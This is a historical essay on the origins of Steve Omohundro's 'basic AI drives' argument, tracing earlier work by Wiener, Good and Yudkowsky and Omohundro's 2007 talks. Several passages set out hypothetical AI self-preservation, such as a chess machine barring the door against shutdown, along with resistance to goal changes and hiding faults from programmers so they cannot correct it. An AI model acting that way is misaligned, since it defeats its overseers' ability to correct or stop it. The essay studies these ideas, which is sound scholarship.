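# The origins of Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives" argument and its presentation at AGI-08

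## The argument, its author and the Singularity Institute

The basic AI drives are a few tendencies that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected in almost any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence, whatever it was built to do. They include self-preservation, protecting existing goals and acquiring resources. Omohundro presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007 and again in March 2008 at AGI-08 in Memphis. AGI-08 was the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task rather than just one. According to the LessWrong Wiki's entry *Basic AI drives*, Omohundro was the first to explore the idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended it as instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals.

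Suppose engineers build a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. It cannot play chess while it is off. If it can foresee the consequences of its actions, and some of those actions affect whether it stays on, it will find that staying on leads to more chess. Because it chooses actions by how well they serve its goal, it will choose the ones that keep it running, even though nobody told it to survive. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its chess, and to resist changes to its goal, since it would play less chess if it had a different one. The same argument applies to a machine whose goal is to prove theorems or earn money.

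Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, stated the argument in a single conditional sentence and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. The argument does not apply to every system. An ordinary chess program searches only over moves on the board, so it cannot represent being unplugged, let alone prevent it. The reasoning also fails for some goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, which Omohundro granted but set aside as irrelevant to most real systems. The word "drive" does not imply feeling. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, which leaves room for designers to do so.

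A few terms recur in every version of the argument. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, such as winning chess games. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is something it pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal, such as keeping the power on so that the next game can start. At the Summit, Omohundro called final goals "fundamental" goals. A self-improving system models its own workings and changes its software or hardware to reach its goals better, as when a chess machine rewrites its search code to look further ahead.

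A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The example in Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, was a chess program that rates each possible future by the total number of games it wins there. Since an agent seldom knows which future an action will bring, it needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome multiplied by its utility:

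EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Invented numbers can illustrate the chess argument in these terms. A machine will win 100 more games if it stays on and none if it is switched off, and there is an even chance that a technician will switch it off tonight. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Barring the door takes the time of two games but raises the chance of staying on to 95 per cent, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 98 = 93.1, and the machine bars the door. If barring the door took so long that only 50 games remained, its expected utility would be 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, and the machine would leave the door alone. The argument therefore gives the machine an incentive to stay on that other losses can outweigh. Omohundro said something similar at the Summit, that agents will follow the drives unless there is an explicit payoff for not following them.

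### Omohundro before Self-Aware Systems

Omohundro came to the subject from physics. His honours thesis at Stanford, Omohundro (1980), *Some Topological Excitations in Physics*, dealt with topology, the study of properties that survive when a shape stretches or bends, and its uses in physical theory. He took degrees in physics and mathematics there and then a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, according to *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, the short biography on his current website. Most of the record of his career comes from pages he controls, but other sources support the outline. For instance, Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory issued Omohundro (1984), *Geometric Hamiltonian Structures and Perturbation Theory*, a paper on the geometry behind a family of approximation methods in mechanics, and a 560-page book on the subject followed in 1986.

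Another 1984 paper is closer to his later interests. According to *Scientific Contributions*, a longer page about his research, the paper showed that smooth partial differential equations can carry out universal computation, so their long-run behaviour is logically undecidable. More than twenty years later, he argued that some of the long-run behaviour of programs that rewrite themselves can be predicted.

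By then he had moved into computing. At Thinking Machines Corporation, which built the massively parallel Connection Machine, he and Cliff Lasser designed StarLisp, a programming language for that computer. Their manual dates from 1986. At the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign he was a professor of computer science, started a group on vision and learning and, by his own account, co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research. The Santa Fe Institute names only Stephen Wolfram as the centre's founder and dates its founding to 1986. The two accounts are compatible if Omohundro was among the first staff. He was also one of the seven original developers of Wolfram's program Mathematica, for which he wrote the three-dimensional graphics.

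Omohundro then held research posts at the International Computer Science Institute and the NEC Research Institute. He led the team behind Sather, an object-oriented language designed to be as fast as C but safer, and published steadily on machine learning. Some of this work was on manifold learning, which uses the fact that data with many measurements often vary in only a few ways. Images of a speaker's mouth are an example, and he and Chris Bregler used the idea to build a lip-reading system. In another approach, which he named model merging, a program first stores single examples, then combines them into more general models only as the data justify it. With colleagues at NEC he built PicHunter, an image search system that estimated how likely each picture in its database was to be the one the user had in mind, and updated these estimates as the user responded.

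By the late 1990s he had a conventional and fairly broad scientific record, with considerable experience in abstract mathematics and probabilistic reasoning. His work on the dangers of AI came later, with Self-Aware Systems. Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, describes it as a think tank for making sure that intelligent technologies have a positive impact, while Omohundro called it his company at the 2007 Summit and said it was working on a self-improving AI.

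### The Singularity Institute in 2007

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, organised the Summit. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then twenty, founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was a technical term for AI whose goals stay compatible with human interests even as the system changes itself. In May 2007 the institute restated its mission as developing safe, stable and self-modifying AGI. Under either wording, it meant to help build the kind of machine that Omohundro was about to analyse.

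Yudkowsky supplied most of the institute's ideas. He had published plans for building a superhuman AI before it existed, and according to the timeline, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a long document on how to design a system whose goals would stay benign, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discusses what those goals should be. A later biography, Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, lists among his concerns a theory of agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their own source code. This clearly overlaps with Omohundro's subject, but the biography was written after the institute changed its name, so it is weak evidence for what occupied Yudkowsky in 2007.

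Tyler Emerson became executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2004, and early in 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 over the following winter and joined the board of advisors in February 2006. In September 2007 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own project, Novamente, became director of research.

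The institute reached the public mainly through its Singularity Summits. The first was a one-day event at Stanford in May 2006, and the second was held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine *Reason*, put the second summit's audience at about 600; a notice on Omohundro's website gives about 1,000. The speakers did not all share the institute's outlook. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted on stage that progress was accelerating in every area, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who joined by video, expected people to merge with their machines. Bailey introduced Yudkowsky as a co-founder of the institute and Omohundro only as a computer scientist, though by 1 October Omohundro's website listed him as a member of the institute's Advisory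 Board.

### Why the origin is in dispute

Omohundro's own biography states that he "discovered the Basic AI Drives" and "invented self-improving AI". The second claim is hard to accept, since in his Summit talk he quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had already described a machine that designs better machines in 1965. The first claim has better support, including from the LessWrong Wiki. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, so the credit comes from a community that might have claimed the idea for itself. Yet by the time of the Summit, the institute had been publishing on the goals of self-modifying AI for six years, the last two and a half of them from the San Francisco Bay Area, where Omohundro gave his talk. Either he worked out the drives for himself or he absorbed some part of them from people who were already discussing them.

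Whether Omohundro reached his argument independently or took it from the Singularity Institute matters because of the setting in which early work on AI risk took place. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field from 2000 to 2012 as closely connected with techno-utopianism and with transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to transform human capacities. A sceptic could therefore suspect that the conclusion about machine subgoals came from the shared assumptions of a small subculture. If Omohundro, a trained scientist from outside that subculture, reached the conclusion by himself, that is some evidence against the suspicion, but if he took it from the institute, his agreement is not independent support, however good his credentials.

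Two researchers' agreement is stronger evidence for a conclusion if they reached it separately. Suppose a careful researcher is four times as likely to reach the conclusion if it is sound as if it is unsound. Two researchers working separately would then multiply the odds in its favour by sixteen, but the factor would stay at four if the second merely repeated the first. Omohundro offered a derivation, so even on the least favourable account of his sources, the right figure is probably between four and sixteen. It could be below sixteen even if he worked separately, because people who have never met can share a mistaken premise, such as that advanced machines will behave like the idealised agents of economics.

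Witnesses can also be given too much weight. Anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, no matter who wrote the premises down first. The origin matters for the parts that nobody can check in this way, above all the judgement that real AI systems will resemble the agent in the argument. The simplicity that Omohundro stressed in 2016 doesn't help settle the history, because several people could easily think of an idea that a child can grasp separately, and a person could also pick it up in a single conversation and later believe it was his own.

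"Independent" can mean at least three things in this dispute, and one can be true without the others. Omohundro's motive for asking the question may have come from the institute even if nothing else did, though that would not affect the argument itself. At the Summit he quoted Good, crediting Yudkowsky, who had used the quotation earlier. He then said that if there was even a slight chance of the machines Good described within decades, people had to understand them in advance. But he was also trying to build a self-improving system, which gave him a practical reason to wonder what it would do.

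Omohundro's proof starts from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and that Leonard Savage, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann extended. They listed axioms that a rational agent should accept and derived from them the rule of maximising expected utility. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any particular set of axioms, so he argued instead that breaking them disadvantages the agent. He rebuilt the theory around what he called vulnerabilities, which are flaws in an agent's preferences or beliefs that make it use resources for no benefit by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers city B to city A, C to B, and A to C would keep driving from one to the next for ever. A system able to repair itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and as it does so it acts more and more like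 a maximiser of expected utility. The underlying theory was standard in graduate economics textbooks, so he did not need the institute to find it. That does not settle whether he was the first to apply it to machines that modify themselves, or whether anyone suggested that he try.

At the Summit, Omohundro's conclusions about what such a machine would do comprised efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His argument counts as independent support for these conclusions only if he reached them without help. Someone who already knows where an argument should end can look for premises that lead there, and an argument found that way is weaker support than one whose author did not know the result beforehand, even if the two are identical. The conclusions may also have come from different sources. He could have met the idea that a machine would guard its goals in someone else's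 writing and still have derived the pressure towards efficiency from economics alone.

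## What had been written about machine subgoals before 2007

Many writers before Omohundro worried about dangerous machines, usually because a machine might follow its instructions to the letter and produce something nobody wanted. An argument about subgoals must also explain why a machine with one goal would come to pursue others, such as staying switched on. The argument is general only if that explanation works for almost any goal.

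### The wrong purpose and the intelligence explosion

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine contains only what its makers put into it and so stays under their control. His main evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and could then beat the man who programmed it. He expected machines to exceed their owners' understanding in more serious matters too. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including the country's survival. A bottle factory set to maximize output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.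 Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

None of these machines has a subgoal of the kind Omohundro described. The bottle factory doesn't resist its owner, who is too slow to stop it. Wiener compared people in the owner's position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. A factory that could foresee the effects of a shutdown would have a reason to hide the unsold bottles, but Wiener did not make that argument.

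He came closest to it in a passage on slavery. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both in full. Clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and he feared that as machines grew more capable, they would come to dominate people in the same way. But the Greek slave had his own interests before he was enslaved, and the analogy does not explain where a machine would get interests that conflict with its owner's. An argument from subgoals is one way to explain this.

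Wiener also doubted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory described real game-playing machines. In a game as complicated as checkers, nobody can work out the best reply to every move, so good players rely on incomplete judgements and on what they know of their opponent's habits. Omohundro later started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, so his argument is open to a similar doubt that real machines may follow the ideal only roughly.

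I. J. Good, whom Omohundro quoted at the Summit, wrote about self-improvement a few years after Wiener's article. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the central passage and dates it to 1966, though the usual date is 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

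Good's argument gives a reason to think that the machine could improve on its own design, but not that it would try to. He may have assumed that people would ask it to. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but did not explain what might make it disobedient. Yampolskiy quotes two other passages from the same period that also do not discuss what the machines would be trying to achieve. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Von Neumann thought that above some critical level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves.

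### The machine that settles the Riemann hypothesis

A better-known example does contain a subgoal. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns the whole solar system into computers to get more computing power for the problem, killing everyone. The computers are only a means to the proof, and the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently hard calculation.

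Writers usually credit the Riemann hypothesis example to Minsky. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig do so in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, but they say only that he once suggested it, without giving a date or occasion. The Minsky passage from the 1960s that Yampolskiy quotes does not mention the Riemann hypothesis or taking resources.

The story was in print by June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) told it near the beginning of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and again in a section on subgoals that defeat the goals they are meant to serve. He did not name Minsky in either passage. In one he attributed the story to an imaginary sceptic, and in the other he treated it as a version of one of the most frequent questions about how Friendly AI might fail. It was therefore probably already in circulation, and Yudkowsky did not present it as his own. Minsky may well have thought of it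 first and told people in conversation, but the credit given to him rests on other people's reports.

Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. The AI might fail to look far enough ahead to notice that destroying the solar system would harm the people it was serving. He thought this unlikely, because a machine able to rebuild the solar system should be able to notice something so obvious, and smaller mistakes of the same kind would appear in the laboratory first. Or the programmers might make the proof the machine's only final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for the sake of other things, and not badly enough to kill six billion people, but an AI given only the order lacks that context. Up to this point, his argument is a more extreme case of Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

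### The list of convergent subgoals

*Creating Friendly AI* is well over two hundred pages long. The edition now available carries the institute's present name, so someone typeset it again after the name changed in 2013. But it is labelled version 1.0 and dated 15 June 2001, and its references to two-gigahertz processors and six billion people fit that date.

The document includes an account of how subgoals arise. Yudkowsky called a final goal a "supergoal". In the kind of system he had in mind, everything else is desirable only so far as the machine expects it to lead to a supergoal. In one worked example, the desirability of an outcome A is 23.75 and that of its absence is 8.94, so bringing A about is worth the difference. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A then has a desirability of

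0.83 × (23.75 − 8.94) ≈ 12.29

If the machine stops believing that the event leads to A, the event loses this value. Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as a way of saving computation. A machine with unlimited computing power would not need them, because it could judge each possible action directly by how much it expected the action to fulfil its supergoals. He thought that a goal system should see itself as approximating this ideal, which is close to the rule of maximising expected utility, though he did not derive it from axioms.

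He also argued at length that an AI would not be selfish. People care about their own survival for its own sake because natural selection worked on individuals, and nothing similar would appear by itself in a program. In one example, an AI that controls a city's traffic needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion, and a man who hates the machine removes one gigabyte. The machine registers an obstacle to predicting traffic, but has no sense that someone has attacked it. In another example, an AI that has broken a toe while crossing a room avoids putting weight on it, because further damage would make it harder to cross other rooms. Both machines have a reason to protect their hardware, but only because damage would interfere with their tasks.

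The general claim comes almost a hundred pages in, in a section headed "Convergent Subgoals". Yudkowsky wrote that some subgoals are convergent across many possible supergoals, so that "they will pop up even if not designed". He thought the most obvious one, gaining personal effectiveness, was a special case of something more basic. A typical goal system favours a future that contains an effective agent with the same goals. An agent with those goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do equally well, but the machine itself is usually the most convenient candidate. By surviving, it ensures that such an agent exists, and by improving itself, it makes that agent more effective.

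On this account, a chess machine would not resist being scrapped if an identical machine took over its games. Yudkowsky had thus concluded that most machines would try to survive and given a reason why they sometimes might not.

He divided the convergent subgoals into those that designers could use and those they should avoid. The useful ones were self-enhancement, curiosity and some equivalent of the human sense of beauty. The ones to avoid were preserving the current supergoals and converting human bodies into "computronium", matter arranged to compute.

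The argument about matter applies to any goal that a machine could fulfil even slightly better with more computing power or physical capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct proof is worth 1 to a machine and anything else is worth 0, and that using up the solar system would raise the chance of a correct proof from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The gain in expected utility is only 0.0009, but if the machine attaches no value to the way the matter is arranged now, nothing offsets the gain and the machine goes ahead. Yudkowsky argued, without numbers, that even an extremely small benefit makes total conversion desirable to a machine with no goal that takes account of what is already there.

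Like Omohundro after him, Yudkowsky claimed that these subgoals arise for goals in general, with exceptions. Both made an exception for a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. A machine has no use for survival after it achieves a goal that nothing can undo. The argument needs goals that benefit from constant maintenance, or that a machine can at least fulfil more completely by continuing to work on them. Yudkowsky also suspected that there was a theorem that every particular goal must have some subgoals that are not convergent.

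Forming alliances is another convergent subgoal, which Yudkowsky described much earlier in the document when discussing whether people should be kind to AIs so that the AIs will be kind in return. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see the use of alliances with its approximate equals, whether it was friendly, selfish, bent on exterminating humanity or devoted to building a 200-foot cheesecake. It would have reason to stay on good terms with people who could hurt it or had something it wanted. This would protect people only while they remained roughly as powerful as the machine. Friendship that lasts after it stops being useful to the machine is not convergent, so programmers would have to build it in.

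### Goals that survive self-modification

A machine that can rewrite its own code could presumably rewrite its goals too, and people often asked why it wouldn't. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would judge any change of goals by the goals it already had. Because its future actions would follow from its goals at the time, it would expect a conflicting goal to lead it to do things it now rated as bad. It would therefore rate the act of adopting that goal as bad too, and would not adopt it.

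Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own measure of success. For example, an AI with a counter that records how many goals it has achieved could break the counter and fill whole solar systems with memory to hold ever larger numbers. Yudkowsky argued that a properly designed AI, considering this future in advance, would judge it by how far its present supergoals had been fulfilled rather than by the number on the counter, and would therefore treat the breakdown as a fault to prevent.

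Another case was an AI that had learned to hit back when punched. It could turn this habit into a final goal, which would save about a millisecond each time, but it would then hit back even when doing so damaged its other goals. By its present standards, that harm would outweigh the time saved, so it would almost certainly keep the habit as a subgoal that it could drop once hitting back stopped being useful.

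The argument assumes a machine that judges possible futures by its present goals and can predict what a change in those goals would do. A machine built to maximise whatever its counter will read tomorrow has no reason not to tamper with the counter. Yudkowsky thought the first design was the right one and explained how it would work, but he did not show that every advanced AI would have it.

Yudkowsky made a related claim about the rest of the machine's software. If a programmer replaced a fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deleted every memory of the original, a self-improving AI would eventually notice the problem and find a fast algorithm again. He wrote that this would be true of any AI with the goal or subgoal of improving its intelligence, whether or not it was Friendly. Such a machine therefore tends to restore useful parts of its design as well as its goals.

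A machine with the wrong goals would also have a reason to deceive people. Yudkowsky noted that an AI whose goals had gone wrong might no longer see its programmers' corrections as desirable, and might hide the fault so that they could not correct it. He suggested that the AI write a readable record of its thoughts to storage it could not alter, so that the record would show the intention to deceive before the deception began. In this example, the machine acts against the people in charge to protect its existing goals, without hating them.

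Yudkowsky wanted designers to prevent this tendency, because programmers would make mistakes about what was good and an AI that preserved its original goals would preserve those mistakes. He proposed that the AI should treat what its programmers had written about its goals as evidence of what the right goals were, and try to keep its goals accurate, which might mean changing them. In Omohundro's later terms, this would be an attempt to explicitly counteract a drive.

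This discussion anticipates Omohundro's argument in some detail, but Yudkowsky did not present it as his main warning. He described convergent subgoals as "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He thought they were mainly useful for predicting what an AI would do if its designers had failed, and he valued them partly because they would produce some good behaviour without designers having to specify it. A reader could remember the document mainly as a proposal for building a benevolent machine.

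### From 2003 to the summer of 2007

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working on machine learning, described the Gödel machine in 2003. It is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the change is worth making. In simplified form, it has to prove that

E[U | rewrite now] > E[U | keep searching]

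where E[U] is expected utility. The machine compares making the proposed change immediately with leaving its code as it is and continuing to look for something better. Yampolskiy groups the design with brute-force methods that examine every possible program up to some length, which in theory would find any improvement there was to find but in practice would need far too much computation.

The Gödel machine uses its present utility function on both sides of the comparison, so it could adopt a different one only if it had proved that doing so would score better by the old one. This is Yudkowsky's argument about goals in mathematical form. The machine also combines self-modification and expected utility in one precise design. But its designer gives it the utility function and the rule for using it, whereas Omohundro proposed that machines that started without these would be pushed towards having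 them. The test for a rewrite also doesn't pick out any subgoals by itself, since which changes pass depends on the utility function and the surroundings.

In the same year, Nick Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has become much more famous than the similar Riemann story, but it illustrates a subgoal slightly less cleanly. All the matter in the Riemann story is a means to the machine's goal, while in Bostrom's example only the factories are purely a means, and some of the matter becomes paperclips, which are the goal itself. Yudkowsky had already used a deliberately silly goal, involving cheesecake, in 2001 to make much the same point, that a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that its goals will make sense to people.

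Yudkowsky returned to the danger in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that circulated in 2006 and came out in 2008. It contains probably the best-known statement of the argument about resources: an AI need neither hate people nor love them, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He now presented this danger as central, whereas *Creating Friendly AI* had treated it as manageable.

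Other people who wrote about self-improving machines in those years did not necessarily discuss subgoals. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) is a useful comparison because its title is so close to Omohundro's subject. Hall based the article on a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, which was due out in May 2007. He submitted it to *Minds and Machines* in October 2006, and it appeared online on 7 September 2007, the day before the Singularity Summit opened.

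Hall asked whether a program could keep improving itself without limit, and he saw reasons for doubt. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both had stopped making progress. Animals learn only up to a fixed limit, and a system that learns quickly does so by favouring some kinds of answer, which restricts what it can learn. Hall's main evidence in favour was the scientific community, which keeps learning even when individual scientists get stuck in their ideas. He reasoned that if people could build one machine as intelligent as a human, they could build many and imitate that community, and he concluded that unlimited improvement was possible.

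At one point in his article, Hall imagined an ideally rational machine that predicts the results of its actions and always takes the best course, which is very close to Omohundro's starting point. But he used it to show how limited human creativity is by comparison. He gave the machine no subgoals and did not ask what it would do to protect itself.

Hall knew that Bostrom and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge feared that self-improvement might happen too fast for people to control, but he gave several reasons not to be alarmed. He wrote that the necessary hardware existed only in about ten supercomputers, all of them expensive and busy. The software did not exist, and the first human-level AIs would probably be secretaries and truck drivers. Runaway improvement would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. These are reasons to expect a slow start,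 but they do not address what a machine would try to do once it was capable enough, which is the subject of an argument about subgoals. Hall cited Bostrom and Vinge but not Yudkowsky. His article shows that an informed author could publish on self-improving AI in 2007 without mentioning convergent subgoals, though one article cannot show how widely people had read *Creating Friendly AI*.

### What was in print by mid-2007

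Six years before the Summit, Yudkowsky had published a general list of machine subgoals that included survival, self-enhancement, the preservation of goals and the acquisition of matter for computing. He claimed that these subgoals arise for a wide range of final goals, explained why, and stated some of the exceptions. Omohundro was therefore not the first to offer such a list, and any claim that he was first has to be narrower.

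This earlier work did not derive the list from a theory of rational choice. In his section on convergent subgoals, Yudkowsky assumed a machine that already chose its actions by their expected contribution to its supergoals, and asked what it would do. He did not give axioms of rational preference or prove that an agent that violates them will be worse off. The section therefore contains no answer to the objection that real AI systems might be muddled collections of habits with no consistent goals.

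A partial reply appears elsewhere in the document, where Yudkowsky imagined an AI that always chose whichever option came first in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel one another out, and if it could modify itself, the incoherence would quickly destroy its mind or bring it to a halt. This resembles Omohundro's idea that inconsistent preferences make an agent waste its resources. But the passage is only a few lines long, and Yudkowsky used it to explain why any real AI would pursue goals. He did not argue, as Omohundro later would, that a machine would repair such flaws in itself.

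That further step would extend the list to machines whose designers had never intended them to maximise anything. By mid-2007 the ideas it required were all available, but in separate work. Economists had developed the axioms, Schmidhuber had described a self-modifying machine that maximised expected utility, and Yudkowsky had listed the subgoals.

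## Omohundro's talks and first paper on self-improving systems, 2007

Omohundro brought these ideas together while running Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build a self-improving machine. Just before the Singularity Summit, he described its goal in a podcast for the technology site ZDNet. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Steve Omohundro* (2007), a short notice of the podcast, his example was a crash of Microsoft Windows. Windows doesn't detect that it has crashed or identify the cause, so a human engineer has to fix it. A self-aware system would repair its own code and learn from the failure. "Self-aware" here meant only that the program has a model of itself and can reason with it.

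### Software that redesigns itself

In a talk at Stanford that October, Omohundro gave his fullest explanation of why anyone would want self-improving software. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) began with accidents caused by programming errors. An overflow error destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket 40 seconds after take-off in 1996. Software that miscalculated radiation doses harmed 28 cancer patients in Panama City, eight of whom died. He added that programmers were slow. A standard formula estimated that a million lines of code would take 5,600 person-months, or about nine lines per programmer per day. During his own work on a parallel programming language, pSather, fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of code over six months before anyone noticed that an unlucky order of events could make it fail. He concluded that people should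 not write software, especially software on which lives depend.

Omohundro wanted programs, rather than people, to write software. A "software synthesis" system would start with an exact statement of a problem, the probabilities of the cases it would meet and a description of the hardware. It would then produce code that provably solved the problem and ran as fast as possible on average. It would have to choose algorithms and data structures before knowing how they would perform, and decide how long to plan before running anything. Omohundro proposed to make these choices by maximising expected utility. The economic theory therefore had a practical use in his work unrelated to dangerous machines. But he gave this account six weeks after the Summit, so we can't tell from it which use he thought of first.

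A synthesis system becomes self-improving when it applies the same methods to itself. Omohundro's definition required the system to have formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and its hardware. The system would monitor its own operation, reason about possible changes and be able to change any part of itself. Nobody had built one, but he knew of at least five groups that were trying.

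He also cited a 2002 theoretical result by Marcus Hutter, who described a single program that can solve any well-defined problem within a factor of five of the time taken by the fastest possible method, if the problem is large enough. It spends most of its time running the best method found so far and the rest searching for a proof that another is better. Omohundro thought the result was useful for thinking about self-improvement but not directly practical.

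### Three audiences in eight weeks

On 9 September, Omohundro spoke at the Summit in San Francisco to between 600 and 1,000 people. He left out the details of his company's system and talked about self-improving machines in general. He derived four drives from economic theory and ended with the values people might want to give such machines. He recommended Bhutan's example of measuring national happiness instead of national product, because people who say openly what they want are more likely to act in ways that bring it about.

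The transcript of this talk appeared on Omohundro's website only at the end of October, but Bailey's article of 11 September already listed all four drives, so Omohundro did not add any of them after the talk. He told the Summit audience that he had written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. He posted *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* on 5 October, and the version now on his website is a revision dated 21 January 2008.

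On 24 October he spoke at EE380, Stanford's colloquium on computer systems. A user named EliezerYudkowsky had added the talk to the events site Upcoming (2007) two days before. The abstract there is almost entirely about programs and hardware, and only its last sentence mentions "broader social implications". The talk was also mostly about programs and hardware. Omohundro named only two drives, self-preservation and acquisition, near the end. He related them to his audience's everyday work, saying that an engineer would naturally build a system that maximises its own performance. He said this would be extremely dangerous, because such a system would have no reason to avoid harming others and would try to take their resources.

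Much of the hardware discussion drew on Eric Drexler's designs for machines built atom by atom. Omohundro calculated that a kilowatt could run ten billion of Drexler's mechanical processors, which together would fit into about a cubic millimetre. Drexler, who was in the room, interrupted to say that Omohundro was overestimating what Drexler's proposed manufacturing device could do.

The last of the three talks was on 4 November at the Vision Weekend of Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation. In *Foresight Vision Talk*, Omohundro (2007) spent about twenty minutes on the argument and then asked the participants to design the year 2030, assuming that self-improving AI and atomic-scale manufacturing existed. Most of his questions were political, such as whether unmodified humans should have special rights, whether there should be limits on copying oneself and how large any single entity should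 be allowed to grow. He announced four drives, but the transcript contains only efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition. Creativity appears in the Summit talk and the paper, but in neither of the later talks.

### From wasted fuel to expected utility

Omohundro argued at the Summit that self-improvement makes some of a program's behaviour easier to predict, even though someone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's, once the program has rewritten itself. He expected self-improvement to turn all AI systems into the same kind of rational agent, whether they started as neural networks, theorem-provers or products of simulated evolution.

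Omohundro began with the physical point that anything an agent does, whether computing or building, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. Vulnerabilities, such as circular preferences, waste them. In his example, an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley.

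Suppose the agent starts in Palo Alto with 100 units of fuel, each leg of the journey takes 5 units, and the agent always considers the next city worth the fuel. It drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where it has used 15 units of fuel and gained nothing. It keeps repeating the loop, and after 20 legs it is out of fuel in Berkeley and would still rather be in Palo Alto.

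Beliefs can be wasteful too. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and the agent values the ticket at 0.6 × 100 = 60. It values a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry at 60 as well. It buys both for 120, and exactly one of them pays out:

100 − 120 = −20

The agent loses 20 whatever the weather. If it had given each possibility a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought the same two tickets from it for 40 each, and it would again have lost 20. An agent can be safe from such bets only if its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to one. Omohundro called them "Dutch bets" and thought them much more important than circular preferences, since few real decisions have certain outcomes. Some decisions resemble roulette, where everyone can calculate the odds, but more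 are like a horse race, where people have to form their own estimates.

Animals also have vulnerabilities, and Omohundro gave an example from when he was younger. A male bird saw its reflection in the bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, those that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring, and the habit of attacking reflections would have died out. But evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that harm animals in the environments where they evolve. Omohundro used this to explain why people are fairly rational in situations that were common in their evolutionary past and make systematic mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

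A self-improving system can anticipate situations it has never met, notice that it would waste resources in one of them, and change itself beforehand. The final step of the argument is a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities acts as though it had a utility function and a set of probabilities and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro didn't go through the proof in any of the talks, but referred his listeners to the paper.

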